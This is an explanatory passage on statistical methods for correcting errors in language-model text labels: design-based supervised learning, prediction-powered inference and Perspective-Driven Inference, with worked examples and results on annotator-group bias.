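Social scientists often want to know how a label varies with something else, such as whether conservative newspapers portray migrants as heroes less often after accounting for the country and year. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for such questions. It has four steps:

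1. Choose texts for people to label, with a known probability π for each text.
2. Use the human labels to train a small statistical model that predicts the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the text. Always make the predictions for texts that were not part of the training.
3. Calculate a corrected value for every text.
4. Use the corrected values instead of labels in the regression.

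The corrected value is

prediction + (R/π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. Suppose people label 1% of the stories, so π is 0.01, and the prediction for one story is 0.2, meaning a 20% chance of a hero. If nobody labelled the story, its corrected value stays at 0.2. If a person labelled it "hero", the value becomes 0.2 + 0.8/0.01 = 80.2, and if a person found no hero, it becomes 0.2 − 0.2/0.01 = −19.8. These values make no sense for a single story, but each labelled story represents 100 stories, and the corrected values match the human labels on average.

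The average is right even if the language model makes more errors about some groups than others. This is guaranteed only if π is known and above zero for every text. If a researcher has people check only the stories that the model labelled "hero", π is zero for the rest, and the correction can't account for the heroes that the model missed. As with prediction-powered inference, the intervals are reliable only if the human sample is reasonably large.

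Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets, using the language models of the time. On a toxicity dataset, the model Flan-UL2 was right only 56.6% of the time, and its estimate of the share of toxic texts was off by 34.8 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the correction reduced this bias to zero, but the typical error of a single estimate was 4.9 points, hardly better than the 5.0 points from the human labels alone. On a misinformation dataset, where the model was right 77.6% of the time, the typical error fell from 5.0 to 4.3 points. The correction therefore protects against inaccurate model labels, but it greatly reduces the human coding needed only when those labels are accurate.

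Labels from newer models still need correcting. Design-based supervised learning gave unbiased results in all three political science studies that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera repeated, including the study of legislators' tweets, in which the uncorrected labels had reversed the difference between the parties. But the confidence intervals were wide when there were few human labels.

Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections trade false discoveries against missed ones. In their tests, 1,000 human labels led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any approach based on model labels. Researchers should therefore report the result from the human sample alone next to the corrected one.

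*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for both methods, the Python package ppi_py and the R package dsl. Researchers should save the model's label probabilities where they can, because *Beyond Hard Labels* reports that using them instead of only the top label can affect how precise the corrected results are.

### What a corrected total leaves wrong

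None of these methods fixes individual labels. In the collection with 10% heroes, the researcher knows after the correction that there are about 10,000 heroes, but 4,000 of them still lack the hero label and 1,800 others wrongly have it. If the model labelled the man on Mill Street a threat, that label stays in the dataset. Anyone who uses the labels to moderate posts, find examples or train another model gets the original errors.

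The corrections also carry over any bias in the human sample. If the coders have the same bias about migrants as the model, their labels will match the model's, and the correction will be close to zero. Collecting more labels from the same coders makes the estimate look more certain without removing the bias.

*AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, shows how much a correction can depend on the choice of annotator. The model labelled 23.3% of the posts educational, and a correction based on the agreed human labels reduced this to 19.5%. Using only the first annotator's labels gave a corrected share of 12.7%, while using only the second's gave 24.0%. The model therefore overused the label by the first annotator's standard and slightly underused it by the second's.

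Statisticians have begun to adapt the corrections for use with imperfect human labels, as in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026). But when annotators disagree because they hold different views, researchers can't use a statistical method to decide whose view the study should report.

### Estimating several groups' views

One answer is to estimate each group's view separately. Mehrotra and colleagues call their method for this Perspective-Driven Inference. Instead of a single share of offensive comments, it produces an estimate for each group of annotators, such as those aged 18 to 34, 35 to 49, and 50 or over. It also tries to spend the human labelling budget where the model does worst:

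1. The language model labels every text.
2. People from all the groups label a small random sample.
3. A second, simpler model learns to predict the size of the language model's errors from the annotators' demographics.
4. The researcher collects more labels in batches, mostly from people for whom the predicted error is large, and updates the predictions after each batch.
5. For each group, the researcher applies the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, with weights to account for the uneven sampling.

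Mehrotra and colleagues tested this with eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on politeness and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, using up to 200 human labels per task. Without correction, none of the models was reliable. Their 95% intervals contained the group's true average at most 73% of the time, whichever way the researchers prompted them.

The table shows the average error for GPT-5.2 on offensiveness, in percentage points, over 20 trials. "Random sampling" is prediction-powered inference with the 200 labels spread at random.

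| Method | Age 18–34 | Age 35–49 | Age 50+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with examples, no correction | 8.01 | 10.06 | 24.54 | 14.21 |
| Random sampling | 2.38 | 3.57 | 5.64 | 3.86 |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 7.31 | 5.57 | 5.24 | 6.04 |

Most of the improvement comes from using human labels at all rather than from how they are chosen. Compared with random sampling, the new method reduced the error for the oldest group by only 0.4 points and increased it for the youngest by 4.9. The youngest group received almost as many labels as under random sampling (85 instead of 87), so the uneven weights are a more likely cause of its larger error than the smaller number of labels. On politeness, the error for the oldest group fell from 13.63 to 11.23 points, while the average error rose from 6.35 to 7.10. Mehrotra and colleagues accept this trade-off and present the method as a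 way to improve estimates for the hardest groups, not for everyone.

The method can help only if the model's errors differ between groups, and often they don't. Mehrotra and colleagues checked three more datasets with the open model GPT-OSS 120B. One contained tweets about Brexit that three Muslim immigrants to Britain and three other people had labelled for hate speech. They ran 21 tests and, after correcting for that number, found no significant difference in the model's error rate between groups. This is some evidence against a general bias towards majority groups, although each test used only about 1,000 labels.

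The next test of Perspective-Driven Inference used the sarcasm dataset, which had the largest gap. The model disagreed with Black annotators 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. The method collected 38% more labels from Black annotators than random sampling did, but the average error for this group fell only from 8.67 to 8.21 points.

Small groups also don't always have large errors. In the offensiveness test, the method collected fewer labels from Black annotators than random sampling did, about 7 instead of 9. The predicted error combines the model's bias with ordinary disagreement inside a group, so a group whose members disagree a lot can get extra labels even if the model estimates its average correctly. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend checking the first random sample for differences in error between groups before choosing this method. A researcher who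 needs a precise estimate for one small group can reserve a fixed number of labels for its members.
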